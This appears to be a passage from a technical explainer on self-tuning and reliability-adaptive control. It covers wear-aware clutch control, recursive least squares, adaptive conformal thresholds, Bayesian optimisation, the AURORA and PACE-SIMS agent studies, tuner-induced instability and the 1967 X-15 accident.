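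Seven runs in a series are too few to observe the point at which 5% have failed. The 95% figures come from curves fitted to the results and are far too uncertain to justify four digits. The reduction in spread is too large to depend on how the curves were fitted, but it comes from one test rig and one kind of pad.

The experiments also exposed two weaknesses that a simulation might have hidden. First, new pads did not sit quite flat, so at first only a small area touched and wore away quickly. The controller responded to this fast wear by making the engagements rougher during roughly the first 500 cycles, although the wear would have slowed down anyway. Second, Meyer's simulation had predicted 4,874 cycles for the fixed setting, 12% more than the real pads typically achieved. A controller that relied on that model to plan wear would have started by overestimating how long the pads would last.

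### What a fleet gains

Meyer, Kaul and Sextro (2015), in *Advantages of reliability-adaptive system operation for maintenance planning*, estimated how much predictable wear helps a maintenance department. They simulated clutches with a planned life of 220 cycles and varied the rate of wear between clutches with a standard deviation of 10%. The clutches lasted about 220 cycles on average with or without control, but control reduced the standard deviation of their lifetimes from 24 cycles to 3. An owner willing to accept early failure in 5% of clutches would have to service the uncontrolled ones after 178 cycles, but could wait until 213 cycles to service the controlled ones.

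The researchers then simulated a fleet of 56 clutches in which every repair took 29 cycles. Availability, the share of time that a clutch is fit for use, rose from 85.9% to 88.0%, and the fleet needed seven repair teams instead of eight. The longer service interval accounts for almost all of this:

178 / (178 + 29) = 86.0%

213 / (213 + 29) = 88.0%

The gain is modest because the repairs themselves take just as long. Even if every clutch lasted exactly 220 cycles, availability would reach only 88.4%. The simulation assumed that worn plates were the only cause of failure. It also left out one of the method's main attractions, which is that a scheduler can change a clutch's planned life to suit the repair teams. For example, it could run one clutch more gently for a while so that a team could first repair another that was about to fail.

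### Wear that nobody can measure or slow down

The controller cannot be more accurate than its measurement of wear. If the sensor overstates the pads' health index by 0.05 throughout a planned life of 4,000 cycles, the controller will keep the false reading on the planned line, and the pads will fail about 200 cycles early. To allow for such errors, Meyer used the 14 runs without full control to find the estimated health index at which pads failed, and set the end of the plan accordingly. This was easy with felt pads because their thickness is simple to measure and he could afford to destroy them. A crack inside a metal shaft is much harder to follow, and few owners can run 14 expensive machines to failure to calibrate a sensor.

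The machine must also have a setting that slows the wear, and engineers must know how much that setting reduces performance. Once the controller has chosen the compromise on its list that wears the clutch least, it cannot slow the wear any further. In the 2015 simulation, the controller kept a clutch to its planned life only while the clutch's wear rate was within about 20% of normal. Choosing a setting is harder when several parts wear, because each has its own health index and a setting that slows wear in one may speed it up in another. Meyer suggested extending the method to handle several such trade-offs, but his experiments covered only one.

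Finally, the failure has to be gradual. If Meyer had not reinforced the pads' mounts, some would have broken without warning while the health index was still high. A controller that compensates for a growing fault can even hide it until the part fails suddenly.

### Learning to spare worn parts

Reinforcement learning can find gentler behaviour when engineers cannot compute the compromises beforehand. *Autonomous Machine Maintenance and Control in Digital Twin Environment* (Hussein, 2022) combined it with a digital twin, a simulation that runs alongside a particular machine. The thesis reports that acting before failure extended the time to failure by an average of 40% in industrial systems and 35% in electric buses. To judge such a gain, an owner also needs to know how much performance was lost. The clutch simulated in 2014 lasted 20% longer than first planned, but with 64% more discomfort.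 Any part of the gain that comes from the twin depends on the twin's accuracy, and Meyer's simulation of a much simpler machine was wrong by 12%.

The clutch problem is harder for a robot that uses a tool in an unfamiliar way, because the contact forces and the damage they cause are difficult to model. *Prolonging Tool Life* (2025) describes a robot that learns by trial to balance finishing its task against prolonging the tool's life. The method computes the stress throughout the tool from its shape, its material and the forces on it. It then counts the stress cycles, which cause fatigue, and uses the count to estimate the tool's remaining useful life. The learning algorithm can therefore compare ways of using a tool without breaking one for each attempt.

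*Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) deals with robots whose joints have already weakened. During training, a program assigns each joint a health level and weakens the joint's movements to match. A neural network learns to estimate these levels, so the robot does not need to be told the true ones after training. The control policy receives the estimates along with the robot's other observations, and can learn to rely less on weak joints and more on healthy ones. This could keep a damaged robot working, but it does not control wear so that the robot lasts until a planned date, and shifting the load might wear out the healthy joints sooner.

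Both methods train on computed damage, so they can learn from far more failures than a workshop could produce. A high training score shows that the policy suits the damage model. To show that real tools or joints last longer, researchers would have to run them to failure with and without the learned policy, as Meyer did with his felt pads.

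## How does a tuner find better settings while the system runs?

Meyer's clutch controller chose its settings from a list of compromises he had computed beforehand. Many machines have no such list, because nobody knows in advance how each setting will affect the results. The tuner has to learn this while the machine does real work. It can estimate how the machine responds and calculate a setting from the estimate, adjust a threshold after every success and error, or model how the score depends on the settings and use the model to choose the next trial.

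### Estimating the machine and trusting the estimate

Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper should press on a parcel with a force of 20 newtons. With less force the parcel slips, and with much more the box gets crushed. The gripper's motor responds to a voltage, and some of the present force persists from one moment to the next:

y(t+1) = a · y(t) + b · u(t)

Here y(t) is the force at step t, u(t) is the voltage, a is the share of the force that persists, and b is the number of newtons that each volt adds. A controller that knew a and b could calculate the voltage that produces the target force r at the next step:

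u(t) = (r − a · y(t)) / b

But b changes as the motor heats up, so a self-tuning regulator keeps estimating a and b from the machine's own data and uses the latest estimates in this formula as if they were the true values. Engineers call this certainty equivalence. *On Self-Tuning Regulators* (Åström and Wittenmark, 1973) analysed one such regulator, which combined a least-squares estimator with a control law that minimises the variance of the output.

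Least squares chooses the values of a and b that minimise the sum of the squared prediction errors. The recursive version updates the estimates after each measurement, so the controller does not have to store or reprocess the old data. Liu (2026), in *Control and Identification in Least-Squares Self-Tuning Regulation with Unknown Input Gain*, gives the update as

θ̂(t+1) = θ̂(t) + [P(t)φ(t) / (1 + φ(t)ᵀP(t)φ(t))] · [y(t+1) − θ̂(t)ᵀφ(t)]

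The last bracket is the prediction error, the measured force minus the predicted force. θ̂ holds the estimates of a and b, and φ(t) holds the present force and voltage. The matrix P describes how uncertain the estimates are and determines how much of the error the rule attributes to each estimate.

Suppose the controller's estimate of a, 0.5, is accurate, with little uncertainty. Its estimate of b is 2, but heat has reduced the true value to 1.6. The present force is 18 newtons, so the controller applies (20 − 9)/2 = 5.5 volts to reach 20 newtons. The force is only 17.8 newtons, an error of −2.2. If P has 0.0001 for a, 0.1 for b and zeros elsewhere, the update multiplies this error by 0.0004 for a and by 0.136 for b. The estimate of a barely changes, and the estimate of b falls from 2 to 1.70. The controller then applies 6.5 volts, and the force rises to 19.4 newtons.

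Each measurement also reduces P:

P⁻¹(t+1) = P⁻¹(t) + φ(t)φ(t)ᵀ

Later errors therefore move the estimates less and less. This suits a machine that stays the same, but a machine that wears or heats up needs a regulator that keeps learning. Engineers often add a forgetting factor slightly below 1, which discounts old data. With a factor of 0.99, a measurement from 69 steps ago counts half as much as a new one. In simulations from *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* (2020), a lower factor made the estimates converge faster but left the matrix P worse conditioned, which makes the calculation more sensitive to small errors.

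The second theorem of *On Self-Tuning Regulators* shows that if the estimates settle, the regulator ends up with the same control law that an engineer would compute from the true values. This result surprised its discoverers because the estimates can be biased. The theorem does not prove that the estimates will settle. Liu proves that a regulator of this type remains stable and eventually tracks any bounded target as well as the noise allows. The proof assumes that the equation has the right form, that the noise meets certain conditions, and that the estimate of b is never exactly zero. The controller divides by that estimate, so a value close to zero produces an enormous voltage, which is one way adaptive controllers can become unstable.

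### Why the inputs have to vary

Suppose the gripper has held a parcel at 20 newtons for a while with a steady 6.25 volts. Every new measurement then gives the controller the same equation:

20 = 20a + 6.25b

The true values, 0.5 and 1.6, satisfy it, but so do 0.9 and 0.32. Both pairs give the right voltage as long as the target stays at 20 newtons. If a heavier parcel then needs 30 newtons, the controller with the wrong pair applies (30 − 18)/0.32 = 37.5 volts instead of 12.5, and the force jumps to 70 newtons and crushes the box. The controller had performed very well until then, and its data could not have revealed the mistake.

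Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it keeps varying enough to distinguish all the unknown values. *Recursive Least Squares with Variable-Direction Forgetting* reports a test of two inputs that did not vary enough. The estimates settled both times, but at different values.

Random disturbances supply some variation, because the controller changes the voltage to counteract them. How much this helps depends on the target. A steering controller, for example, tries to keep the robot's deviation from its path at zero. With r = 0, the control formula becomes u = −(a/b) · y, so the controller needs only the ratio of a to b. Liu shows that this ratio then becomes accurate much faster than a and b themselves. The squared error of the ratio falls at least as fast as (log log n)/n, where n is the number of measurements, while the squared error of the full estimate falls only as (log log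 log n)/(log n). Going from a thousand measurements to a million divides the first expression by more than 700 but reduces the second by only about a quarter. Good steering is therefore weak evidence that the controller's model of the machine is right. With a constant target other than zero, the faster rate applies to both the ratio and the full estimate.

The controller can also vary the input on purpose, for example by adding a little random voltage. *Asymptotically Vanishing Excitation Without Loss of Parameter Convergence* (2026) reports simulations in which the estimates never reached the true values when the input was only two regular oscillations. They did reach them with added noise, whether the noise was constant or faded over time. But reducing the uncertainty faster required keeping the noise strong for longer, and no intermediate choice improved both the speed and the noise. *Optimal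 experimental design and some related control problems* (2008) describes the same conflict for a tuner that seeks the best constant setting. Once the tuner stays at that setting, its data no longer identify the values it needs. For the gripper, the extra noise means pressing some parcels slightly too softly or too hard in order to press later ones correctly.

A tuner can experiment on running software in a similar way. *SimCA* (Shevtsov, Weyns and Maggio, 2019) describes a tuner that tries different settings in a running program and fits linear models to the results. It creates a controller for each goal and combines their outputs with the simplex method, a standard procedure for optimising under linear constraints. Most earlier tuners of this kind could only hold a quantity at a fixed value or optimise it. This one can also keep a quantity, such as the failure rate of a web server's calls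 to other services, below a limit, so an owner can state a reliability requirement directly. In tests on an underwater survey vehicle and a network of sensors, it met all three kinds of goal. Its formal guarantees depend on how accurately its equations describe the software.

### Settings prepared in advance

In gain scheduling, engineers prepare a table of settings for different conditions, which avoids estimation while the machine runs. An aircraft's controller, for example, measures altitude and speed, then applies the matching settings from its table. The robot's table could list a voltage rule for each combination of parcel weight and motor temperature.

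A table needs no variation in the inputs, since the controller learns nothing while it works. The controller responds as soon as the measured condition changes, whereas a self-tuning regulator has to make some errors first. Engineers can also test every entry in advance, as with Meyer's list. But the table covers only the causes they thought of. If the gripper's pads become slippery with dust and the table has no column for dust, the controller will keep using settings for clean pads. A self-tuning regulator can sometimes compensate for a cause nobody has identified, as long as the effect shows up in its estimates.

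Meyer's clutch controller combined the two approaches, since it used an estimated wear rate to choose from its prepared list.

### A threshold that moves after every error

The regulator needs an equation for the machine, which is hard to write for a camera that recognises parcels or an AI agent that answers customers. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) proposed a rule that needs no such equation, works with any prediction program and adjusts a single number.

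Suppose the robot guesses each parcel's weight from a camera image and chooses a grip that suits a range of weights around the guess. A scale at the packing bench later measures the true weight. If that weight lies outside the range, the robot has made an error, because its grip may have been wrong. The robot sets the width of the range from a record of how far its recent guesses were from the true weights. With a threshold of 0.05, the range extends far enough on each side of the guess to cover 95% of those differences. With a threshold of 0.02, it covers 98%, so the range is wider and errors are less likely.

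The guesses may become worse if a supplier changes its boxes, and a threshold of 0.05 may then produce errors on 15% of parcels. Gibbs and Candès correct for this by moving the threshold after every outcome:

α(t+1) = α(t) + γ · (α − err(t))

Here α is the error rate the owner wants, and α(t) is the current threshold. err(t) is 1 after an error and 0 after a success, and γ sets the size of the steps. With α = 0.05 and γ = 0.01, an error lowers the threshold by 0.0095 and a success raises it by 0.0005. It takes 19 successes to undo one error, so the threshold stays level only when one parcel in twenty goes wrong. If errors are more frequent, the threshold falls and the ranges widen.

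If the threshold falls below zero, the range becomes unlimited. No grip suits every possible weight, so the robot passes the parcel to a person. This handover counts as a success because an unlimited range always contains the true weight. Starting from 0.05, six errors in a row bring the threshold to −0.007. The robot then hands over the next 14 parcels while the threshold climbs back to zero.

This is also what makes the error rate provable. Adding up all the updates over T parcels gives

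α(T+1) = α(1) + γ · (αT − number of errors)

The threshold can never fall below −γ, because no error can occur once it is negative. With the numbers above, the robot therefore makes at most 0.05T + 6 errors, or 56 in the first thousand parcels. In the other direction the threshold cannot rise above 1 + γ, because above 1 the range is empty and every attempt counts as an error. Gibbs and Candès combine the two limits in one bound:

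|errors/T − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT)

For the robot, the right-hand side is 96/T. After 10,000 parcels, the error rate is between about 4% and 6%, and after 100,000 it is within 0.1 percentage points of the target. The bound holds whatever happens to the parcels or the camera, even if somebody chooses the parcels to deceive the robot.

The researchers tested the rule on daily stock volatility, with a target error rate of 10% and γ = 0.005. A fixed threshold failed badly at times, such as on shares of the mortgage company Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis. The moving threshold kept the two-year average error rate about as close to 10% as chance would allow. The researchers chose the four stocks in their main comparison because the fixed threshold had clearly failed on them, but the moving threshold worked on all 12 stocks they examined. They also predicted the votes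 for Joe Biden in about 3,000 American counties in the 2020 election, working from east to west. The fixed threshold made too many errors at each change of time zone, while the moving threshold stayed near its target error rate.

### What the error guarantee leaves open

The guarantee depends on every error being recorded. If a faulty scale at the packing bench records half of the errors as successes, the rule will hold the recorded error rate at 5% while the true rate is 10%. If reports arrive late, the robot may handle hundreds of parcels with a threshold that it should already have lowered. Gibbs and Candès designed the rule for outcomes that arrive at every step, and they list delayed and batched outcomes as an open problem. The rule therefore suits a robot with a scale at the end of its route better than a customer-service agent whose mistakes surface weeks later.

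The system must also have a cautious option that is always available and never counts as an error. If the robot had to carry every parcel and misjudged 10% of them even with its widest range, the threshold would keep falling by an average of 0.0005 per parcel without bringing the error rate below 10%. For an AI agent, the cautious option might be to ask the user or stop. The option must itself be safe, unlike stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway.

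Even when both conditions hold, the robot can meet its 5% error target exactly while people do all the useful work. If the camera broke and every limited range were wrong, the robot would repeatedly make one error and then hand over 19 parcels. The owner therefore has to watch the share of parcels the robot hands over as well as the error rate. The bound also covers only the average over all parcels, so the robot could misjudge half of the glassware and almost none of the books and still meet its target.

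γ determines how quickly the threshold reacts. With γ = 0.1, a single error at a threshold of 0.05 would send the next nine parcels to people. With a very small γ, the threshold would hardly move while the robot went on making errors. Gibbs and Candès show that the best value grows with the square root of the rate of change, but an owner rarely knows that rate beforehand. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) introduced a version that adapts to the size of the change. It also gives bounds for shorter periods that, unlike the earlier bounds, don't require knowing the size of the change or keeping the same fitted prediction model throughout.

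### Choosing which setting to try next

Bayesian optimisation is useful when only a few trials are practical and nobody has an equation for the result. The tuner builds a statistical model of how the score depends on the settings. For every setting it has not tried, the model gives a predicted score and a measure of uncertainty. The tuner uses both to choose the next trial, runs it, adds the result to the model and repeats.

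Suppose the owner of the warehouse robot scores each speed by the parcels delivered per hour and subtracts 100 for every drop. At 1.0 metre per second the score is about 54. Before this trial, the model predicted a score of 45 at every speed, with a standard deviation of 10. A Gaussian process, the usual choice of model, assumes that similar speeds have similar scores. If ρ is the correlation between the scores at 1.0 metre per second and at another speed, and measurement noise is negligible, the new prediction for that other speed is

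mean = 45 + ρ · (54 − 45)

standard deviation = 10 · √(1 − ρ²)

The tuner then needs a rule for comparing a good but familiar setting with an uncertain one. A common rule adds some multiple of the standard deviation to the mean and picks the highest total. Here the multiple is 1:

| Speed (m/s) | Correlation with 1.0 m/s | Predicted score | Standard deviation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 53.1 | 4.4 | 57.5 |
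| 1.3 | 0.5 | 49.5 | 8.7 | 58.2 |
| 1.6 | 0.1 | 45.9 | 9.9 | 55.8 |

The tuner tries 1.3 metres per second, although 1.1 has a better predicted score, because the score at 1.3 could be much higher than predicted. With a multiple of 0.5, it would have chosen 1.1. A higher multiple makes the tuner explore more, so it is less likely to miss a good setting but runs more trials that turn out badly.

Noise is a serious problem when the score depends on rare failures. The number of drops in a batch of 10,000 parcels can vary from 4 to 17 by chance alone, so the measured score at 1.0 metre per second could be anywhere from about 58 down to 50. That range is wider than the gap between the predicted scores for 1.1 and 1.6. The model can allow for noise, but the tuner then has to repeat trials, which take about a week each. Each trial also exposes real parcels to a setting that may be poor, and keeping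 trials within a safety limit requires further rules about which settings the tuner may choose.

Databases suit the method better, because a computer can measure their speed within minutes. In 2017, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University introduced OtterTune, which used Gaussian processes to tune database settings. It stored the results of earlier tuning sessions and reused those from workloads similar to the new one. It tuned for measures of speed, such as how long a query takes. A faster database is not necessarily less likely to lose data or crash, so an owner who wants reliability would have to include such failures in the score.

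Caldas and colleagues' evolutionary tuner for their health monitor also fits a model to its measurements, but it uses ordinary regression and does not choose trials to learn about uncertain settings. One part of the tuner adjusts the starting point and step size of the search for adaptation strategies so that the search finishes sooner.

### AURORA: language models that redesign a controller

All these rules work within limits engineers have fixed, such as the form of an equation or a list of adjustable settings. A language model can also change the equation or rewrite the controller's code. In *AURORA*, Li, Li and Chen (2025) used language models to design controllers for complicated simulated systems and redesign them when performance declined.

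Some of these systems have thousands of variables, too many for a controller to process in real time. Engineers therefore build a reduced model that keeps only the most important behaviour, and design the controller around it. AURORA divides this work among several AI agents, which choose a reduction method, collect data, build the model and design the controller. A shared coding agent writes the programs, then tests and revises them until they pass.

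Once the controller is running, an evaluation agent checks the tracking error, the gap between the system's output and the output it should follow. If the error grows too large, the agent looks for one of three causes:

- The system has started to behave in ways that the reduced model leaves out. AURORA collects new data and extends the model.
- The model has the right form, but its numbers have drifted. AURORA updates them by recursive least squares with a forgetting factor of 0.99.
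- The model is still accurate, but the controller is inadequate. AURORA changes how strongly the controller may act.

To test the diagnosis, the researchers deliberately caused each problem 50 times across five systems. AURORA identified the cause in 136 of the 150 cases, or 91%. It recognised drifting numbers least often, in 84% of cases, because slow drift looks much like noise. On three systems, the average tracking error was 7.11% without any adaptation and 6.52% with the full method. When AURORA rebuilt everything after each decline instead of finding the cause, the error was 7.20%, slightly higher than without adaptation.

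The language models never control the system directly. A redesign takes 3 to 12 minutes, while the old controller keeps running. A new controller must pass checks on its stability and margin for error before it takes over. If it fails, AURORA tries once more, and if the second design also fails, it returns to the last verified controller and reassesses the whole problem. AURORA also waits a minimum time between changes, because switching too often can make a system unstable even when each controller is stable. The researchers proved that a long enough wait prevents this in the linear systems, but they had no proof for the nonlinear ones, such as the robots, and relied on tests.

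Tests on eight simulated systems, including parts of a space station, a quadrotor and a steel-cooling process, compared AURORA with other methods. The tests changed important physical properties, such as mass, up or down by 20%. A method succeeded on a system if the controller was stable, the reduced model was accurate and no limit was broken in any test.

| Method | Systems controlled successfully | Reduction in tracking error |
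|---|---|---|
| Fixed controller by an expert | 8 of 8 | (baseline) |
| Gain scheduling | 8 of 8 | 3.1% |
| Recursive least squares | 7 of 8 | 4.8% |
| Same design rules as a script, without a language model | 5 of 8 | 1.4% |
| AURORA with GPT-5 | 7 of 8 | 8.9% |

AURORA improved performance but did not reduce failures. It tracked its targets more closely than the other methods did, but it failed on one of the eight systems, while the expert's fixed controller and the gain-scheduled one succeeded on all of them. The improvement may also be smaller than the averages suggest. Li and colleagues' figures for the seven systems where both methods worked imply that AURORA reduced error by 8.6% and recursive least squares by 6.2%, a gap of 2.4 percentage points instead of 4.1.

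AURORA's clearer benefit is that it saves labour. It designed a controller in 10 to 65 minutes, compared with two to four hours for a specialist, although only five of the eight systems needed no human help. The result also depended on the language model. With Llama 4 Maverick, AURORA succeeded on four systems, and the average tracking error was 18.6% higher than the expert's. None of the tests involved a physical machine.

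### PACE-SIMS: an agent that tunes a measuring instrument

*PACE-SIMS* (Ievlev, Hare and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that ran a real instrument at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. The instrument fires ions at a sample and analyses the particles that fly off to reveal the sample's composition layer by layer. Every measurement destroys the spot it examines, so a tuner that learns by trying poor settings would use up the sample. For this reason, the researchers think optimisation methods such as those used for microscopes are a bad fit.

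They had the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, study four thin films of tungsten oxide. A good measurement had to contain 50 to 60 data points across the oxide layer. The main setting was how long the instrument wore away the surface between one scan and the next. If it wears away too much each time, it gets through the layer in too few scans. When the number of points was outside the range, the agent applied a simple rule:

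new setting = current setting × (measured points / target points)

With a target of 55, for example, a result of 48 points would shorten the time by about 13%. The agent discarded the faulty measurement, repeated it at a spare spot and kept the corrected setting for that film.

After each measurement, the plan allowed the agent to accept the result, correct the setting and repeat, repeat once without changes, or stop and call a person. Before the run, one human review covered the scientific plan and another covered the program with its safety limits. A separate control program enforced those limits, and the agent could use only the operations the researchers had given it.

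The session lasted 8.1 hours and included 35 measurements, of which 30 passed and five had to be repeated. Three of the five were the first measurements on the second, third and fourth films, which had too few or too many points (48, 66 and 45) because the setting that worked for the first film didn't suit the others. The other two failed because the ion source faltered during a measurement. The agent repeated the measurement, found the signal still about 30% too low, and called an operator, who realigned the source. The last 28 measurements needed no human intervention.

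The count of 30 depends partly on the agent's own judgement. Only 21 measurements met every criterion, and the plan let the agent decide whether some deviations mattered. But the researchers also checked the results against measurements they had hidden from the agent. During the run, the agent had inferred how fast the films wore away, and its rates agreed with an independent calibration to about 1%.

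Unlike AURORA, this tuner probably did reduce failures. Ievlev and colleagues argue that a single fixed setting would have put three of the four films outside the required range, spoiling 18 of the 24 planned measurements. They report no comparison run with a fixed setting, so this is an inference from one session on one instrument. The inference is convincing because the first measurement on each of those three films did fail, and no film had too few or too many points again after its correction.

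Most of that benefit came from the one-line rule, not the language model. The researchers acknowledge that ordinary automation with the same criteria would have made the same three corrections, and a program they wrote afterwards reproduced the run's decisions from the recorded data. The agent was useful when the ion source faltered, a fault nobody had written a specific rule for. It traced the weak signal to the source instead of the sample and stopped before using up more spare spots.

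## How can self-tuning itself cause failures?

A tuner can make a machine fail even when it follows its update rule exactly, its feedback signal is accurate, and its target is sensible. Usually the tuner's corrections are too strong for the machine, which may respond later or more sharply than the designers assumed.

### Corrections based on old readings

Suppose the warehouse robot's gripper is pressing 10 newtons too hard, and at every step the controller changes the force by 1.2 times the error in its latest reading. If the reading is current, the next error is

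e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 · e(t) = −0.2 · e(t)

so the error shrinks to a fifth of its size each time. If the reading is one step old, the rule becomes

e(t+1) = e(t) − 1.2 · e(t−1)

and the error grows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current reading | 10 | −2 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading one step old | 10 | 10 | −2 | −14 | −11.6 | 5.2 | 19.1 | 12.9 | −10.1 | −25.5 |

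At step 2 the force is 2 newtons too low. But the controller is still using the reading from step 1, when the force was 10 newtons too high, so it lowers the force by another 12 newtons.

With a delay of d steps, this kind of loop settles only if each correction is smaller than 2 · sin(π / (4d + 2)) times the error. The limit is 2 for a current reading, 1 for a delay of one step and 0.62 for two. If customers take four weeks to report damage, a tuner that updates weekly has to correct less than 35% of the error each time. A tuner that makes larger corrections should wait for the results of one change before making the next.

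### Conditions unlike those used for tuning

A wrong model can make corrections too strong even when the readings are current. Wang, Hoffmann and Lu (2022), in *AgileCtrl*, demonstrated this with SmartConf, a program that adjusts the settings of other software while it runs. SmartConf uses the rule

new setting = old setting + ((1 − p) / α) · error

where α is the estimated effect of the setting on performance and p makes the rule more cautious. SmartConf calculates both from training runs and then keeps them fixed.

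One test involved HDFS, a system that stores files across many computers. While HDFS adds up the space its files occupy, it blocks requests to write new data. SmartConf controlled how many files HDFS could count before letting the writes through, to keep the slowest requests near 20 seconds. In training, with the full processor available, SmartConf estimated that each file added 0.00005 seconds and set p to 0.53, so it tried to correct 47% of the error at each step.

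The researchers then reduced the processor time available to HDFS. If halving the processor time doubles the time per file, the same rule corrects 94% of the error instead of 47%. The middle column below extends that calculation, and the last column gives the observed results.

| Processor time available | Share of the error corrected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47% | Settled |
| 50% | 94% | Settled |
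| 20% | 235% | Oscillated around the goal |
| 10% | 470% | Jumped between about 1 and 90 seconds |

The loop failed where the calculation predicts, once the correction exceeded twice the error.

HDFS kept running despite the oscillation, but a program that exceeds its memory limit may crash. In a second test, SmartConf controlled the length of a queue in HBase, a database. It had trained on 1-megabyte requests and handled 2-megabyte requests. With 5-megabyte requests, it underestimated the queue's memory needs, and HBase crashed after about a tenth of the work.

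AgileCtrl, a framework by Wang and colleagues, adds another loop that compares predicted and measured performance and gradually corrects α. If the error grows several times in a row, AgileCtrl also reverses the direction of its corrections. The researchers compared it with three alternatives on five software settings, each at four levels of change from the training conditions. One alternative used a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

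| Method | Worked | Oscillated | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmartConf, with a fixed model | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Model refitted by linear regression | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Model updated by a Kalman filter | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| AgileCtrl | 19 | 0 | 1 |

Refitting the model while the software ran was worse than never updating it. Refitting failed on four of the five settings even when conditions matched the training runs, probably because a few noisy readings could change the model too much.

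AgileCtrl's score leaves out a sixth setting from SmartConf's original tests. On that setting, AgileCtrl corrected its model too slowly to prevent failure. The researchers attribute this to their small cluster of computers and expect AgileCtrl to work on a large one. AgileCtrl also has constants that somebody still has to tune, such as the number of readings it considers.

### Motion that the model leaves out

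AgileCtrl can correct α because its model has roughly the right form. The problem is harder when the machine can move in ways the model doesn't include. Control theorists completed stability proofs in the late 1970s that assumed designers knew certain facts about a machine's response, including an upper limit on its complexity. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) showed in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics* that controllers with such proofs could become unstable when that assumption was false.

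They simulated a machine that behaved as the controller's model assumed, except for an additional fast, heavily damped vibration. The controller multiplied the measured output by a gain, K, to decide how hard to push back, and the tuner adjusted K. According to the simple model, the machine is stable at any positive gain. With the vibration included, a standard stability test on the researchers' equations requires

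31 × 259 > 229 + 458K

so the real limit is a gain of about 17. The simulations started at 0.65, but nothing in the tuner's rule kept the gain below 17.

The vibration also delayed the machine's response to fast commands. At about 2.6 cycles per second, the response lagged by half a cycle, so corrections pushed the machine further in the direction it was already moving. When the researchers applied a command oscillating at that rate, the system became unstable within 20 seconds. It settled when they halved the rate.

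### Drift during quiet operation

The same tuner could fail even when the target never changed. Its rule multiplies the error by the measured output and adds the product to the gain. When a disturbance makes both quantities oscillate at the same frequency, with sizes a and c and a time shift φ between them, their product has an average of ½ · a · c · cos φ. Unless that average is zero, the gain keeps moving in one direction:

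K(t) = K(0) + ½ · a · c · cos φ · t + (terms that stay bounded)

A constant disturbance has a similar effect. In one simulation, the target was zero and a disturbance added 3 units to the measured output. Rohrs and colleagues report that the output settled for a long time while the gain kept growing, and then the system became unstable. Their equations imply that the remaining error was about 3 / (1 + 2K) and that the gain grew at a rate equal to the square of that error:

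| Time (approximate) | Gain | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.65 | 1.30 |
| 24 seconds | 5 | 0.27 |
| 3 minutes | 10 | 0.14 |
| 13 minutes | 17 | 0.09 |

An operator watching only the error would have seen it improve for 13 minutes before the controller failed. A disturbance half as large would also have caused the failure if it had persisted, but it would have taken four times as long.

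The gain can drift because a steady target leaves the data uninformative, as it did for the gripper. If the drift makes the machine unstable, the instability may produce varied data from which the tuner can find a better gain. The machine then settles, and the drift can restart. Control engineers call these sudden episodes of instability "bursting".

A self-tuning regulator that gradually forgets old data has a related weakness. Suppose the gripper's force is held constant at 20 newtons and the forgetting factor is 0.99. The variance of the regulator's estimate of how much force comes from the voltage and how much persists grows a thousandfold in about 690 steps, or seven seconds at 100 steps per second. If that variance rises from 0.0001 to 0.1 and a heavier parcel then raises the target to 30 newtons, a one-newton error in a reading will change the estimated effect of the voltage about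 200 times as much as it would have before the force was held constant.

### Changes that stop the drift

Rohrs and colleagues concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence, and they reported similar problems in Åström and Wittenmark's self-tuning regulator. Filtering the measurements did not solve the basic problem. During the 1980s, control theorists developed several changes to the update rule that did stop the drift in many systems:

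- A dead zone stops the tuner from learning when the error is small. With a threshold of 0.5, the gain in the example above would stop growing at 2.5.
- Leakage continually pulls the gain back towards a chosen value. If the tuner subtracted a tenth of the current gain every second, the gain would also settle at 2.5.
- Projection keeps the gain within fixed bounds, such as 0 to 10.

Each method has a drawback. The dead zone leaves an error of up to 0.5 uncorrected, and leakage pulls the gain away from its best value even when there is no disturbance. Projection protects the machine only if engineers know enough about the omitted motion to set the bound below 17. Engineers can also vary the command deliberately, or pause learning when the data are uninformative.

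### The X-15 accident of November 1967

The best-known accident involving an adaptive controller happened long before these changes. The X-15 was a rocket plane that NASA and the US Air Force flew at up to Mach 6.7. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in the thin air at the top of a flight but a powerful effect lower down. One of the three aircraft therefore carried the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that adjusted its own gains. The controller kept each gain as high as possible and lowered it when it detected the small oscillation that is an early sign of instability.

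On 15 November 1967, that aircraft broke up in flight and its pilot, Major Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes it as the only aerospace accident to kill a crew member on a vehicle with an adaptive flight controller.

According to NASA (2015), the trouble started in an experiment on the wing, where engineers had fitted a probe with a commercial motor that had worked without problems at lower altitudes. In the thin air of this flight, the motor's high-voltage parts caused electrical arcing, which disturbed the aircraft's guidance and control systems. Adams was also using a flight instrument that engineers had modified for another scientific task, and it didn't show which mode it was in. Ground controllers did not tell him about the faults they could see because they assumed he knew more than they did.

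The timeline in Barshi, Statler and Orr's *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident* separates the loss of control from the controller's instability:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:33:39 | Adams reports that the aircraft feels "squirrelly" |
| 10:34:01 | He reports a spin |
| 10:34:30 | The aircraft leaves the spin in an inverted dive at 45 degrees |
| 10:34:37 | The MH-96 starts a sustained oscillation |

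The oscillation started 36 seconds after Adams reported the spin, so it can't have caused the spin, but it did prevent him from pulling out of the dive. The gain was too high for the increasingly dense air, and the control surfaces could not move fast enough to follow the commands. The aircraft pitched up and down with growing force until it broke apart. NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971) lists this limit on the surfaces' speed among the problems found during development, before the first flight.

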